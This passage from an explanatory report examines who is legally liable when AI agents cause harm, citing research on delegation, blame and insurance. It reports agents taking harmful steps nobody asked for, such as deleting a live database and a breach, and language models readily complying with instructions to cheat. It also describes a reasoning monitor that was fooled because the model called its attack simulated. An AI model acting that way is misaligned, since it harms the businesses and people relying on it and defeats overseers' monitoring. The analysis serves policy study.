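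Derek Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that experts and policymakers want the companies to face consequences, but that current law may offer no clear way to impose them. At a Senate hearing the day after the lawsuit, the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, proposed the simpler principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". He plans a bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Depending on its wording, such a law could impose liability without proof of intent or carelessness.

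### Negligence and consumer law

A negligence claim requires a lack of reasonable care that caused a loss of a kind the law compensates, even if nobody intended a break-in. Anthropic's own report lists precautions that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet before a test and watching the logs as it ran. OpenAI would have to explain why an observation in late May did not reach the people who restarted the tests in July.

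Proving the loss may be harder. Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. Hugging Face could point to the cost of investigating and securing its systems. If OpenAI is right that no personal information was exposed, the Australian government may have little to claim beyond its staff's time. A company that entered a system and only looked around might owe almost nothing.

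The rental companies that suffered losses in the PocketOS case had contracts with PocketOS, so they would probably complain to it first. PocketOS would then have to pursue Cursor or Railway under its own contracts. The EU's new product liability rules would not help such businesses even in Europe, because the rules exclude data that the owner uses professionally.

Consumer law offers another route because it can target what a company promised. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. If that description was misleading, a regulator could act on it without deciding whose act the deletion was. Cursor could reply that it said the guardrails can stop such commands, not that they always will. Brinsa points out that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, supported a similar case in 2024 against DoNotPay, which was accused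 of deceiving consumers about what its AI could do.

Ferguson has also argued that when AI companies said a system had escaped human control, the logs later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. That fairly describes some of Anthropic's tests, where the instruction was to break in, with no stated limits. It fits the Medicare breach and the PocketOS deletion less well, because in both cases people gave an ordinary task and the agent added the harmful step. The FTC, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, may still be able to act on poor safeguards or late disclosure. According to Zweifel-Keegan, companies will need records of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied.

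### How delegating changes people

The people in these incidents seem to have given their instructions in good faith. Other users may prefer not to know how an agent reaches its goal, and they can avoid finding out by giving it incomplete instructions.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them and gave it explicit rules, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a three. Another group gave the machine only a goal, by choosing a point on a scale between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

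About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, and about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. Honesty fell to between 12% and 16% when they only had to set a goal by moving a dial towards profit. Writing a rule that turns a three into a six is plainly an instruction to lie, but a participant who moves the dial can get a false report without explicitly asking for one.

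The stakes were small, and a dial that let participants openly trade accuracy for profit is an unusually direct temptation. The result still matters for the rules on bad means, because a law that excused users whenever they had only named a goal would reward the kind of vagueness that led most participants to cheat.

In other studies, Köbis and colleagues compared human agents with language models that received written instructions. When asked to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, depending on the task. The language models, which included GPT-4 and others that newer models have since replaced, complied roughly 60% to 95% of the time. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

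A dishonest principal who asks human staff to do something wrong risks a refusal, and perhaps a witness. Delegating to a program removes much of that risk. A program's bad act may therefore be one the user would not have regretted, and courts will sometimes need the user's exact words to determine whether it was.

### Whom observers blame

When an automated system causes harm, outsiders may blame a person who had only limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) compares the human nearest to the system with the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. She calls this person a moral crumple zone because the blame they take protects the technology and the company behind it.

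One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that height, then stalled the aircraft. Many accounts emphasised their errors and gave less attention to a system that had done most of the flying and then left them to take over just as the speed readings failed.

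In 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had to watch the road and take over if necessary. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been careless, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a road where almost nothing went wrong.

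Experiments partly support Elish. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge accidents in cars where a human and a machine shared control. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one. If both had, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

People may receive less blame or punishment for a bad outcome when software was involved. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers who harmed others avoided punishment more easily if they had delegated the task to a machine rather than to a person. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), participants exchanged messages using AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, they held the AI partly responsible and blamed their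 human partner less.

The results are compatible if observers look for someone who could have stepped in at the last moment, such as the driver at the wheel, rather than a manager who set a goal a week earlier. None of the experiments involved an AI agent working alone for hours, so they are only a rough guide to how a jury would see the Medicare breach.

In shopping assistants, the approval button is the feature most likely to shift blame for the program's actions onto the user. If Ana taps "confirm" under a summary that leaves out the ink subscription, the provider has a record that she agreed.

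### Who could foresee, prevent and pay

Brinsa uses a customer complaint to show how control is divided among the user, the deployer and the developer. A user asks an AI agent to draft a reply to the complaint. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent then sends out private information. The user's request was harmless, and the leak required both the deployer's choice and the developer's.

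Users can state a limit, but they see too few runs to foresee how a particular model will behave, and most have less money than the other parties involved. It is reasonable to hold them responsible for what they asked for and for ignoring warnings, but requiring them to foresee a break-in by a software research assistant would place a heavy burden on them.

Deployers choose what an agent can reach, and PocketOS did not need to know anything about language models to keep an agent away from its live database. But it was limited to the controls available to it. According to Crane, its hosting company, Railway, did not let customers restrict a token to certain operations, so Railway held some of the power to prevent damage that a deployer usually has. Comparisons of user, deployer and provider easily overlook such suppliers.

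Anthropic's tests partly support the argument that providers are best placed to prevent errors. The company reports that the security filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents, and that those in its coding product would have blocked two. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning described everything as simulated and the monitor accepted that description. A provider also cannot know which of a customer's databases has no proper backup.

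This comparison is hardly necessary for the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, because each company held all the roles except where an outside partner had built the test. The companies could also afford to pay. Customers' cases will be harder, partly because software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a clause, however much damage the agent did, a small business that pays 40 euros a month could recover at most 480 euros.

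Insurance can help when the responsible party cannot afford the loss. Suppose 10,000 small businesses use coding agents, and each year one in 2,000 suffers a loss of 50,000 euros. The five losses total 250,000 euros, so an insurer could cover them for 25 euros per business plus its own costs. It could also encourage precautions by charging less to businesses that keep separate backups or restrict their agents' access.

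The calculation assumes that the losses are independent. If all the businesses use the same model and a faulty update affects a tenth of them on the same day, the losses come to 50 million euros, 200 times the expected annual total. Insurers have worried about this for some time. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not a provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

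Some specialist insurers instead sell policies for AI errors, usually after assessing the system. Their willingness to sell them will depend on data about how often agents fail, most of which belongs to the providers. A business that relies on an older general policy may not learn until after an accident whether the policy covers unintended acts by its software.
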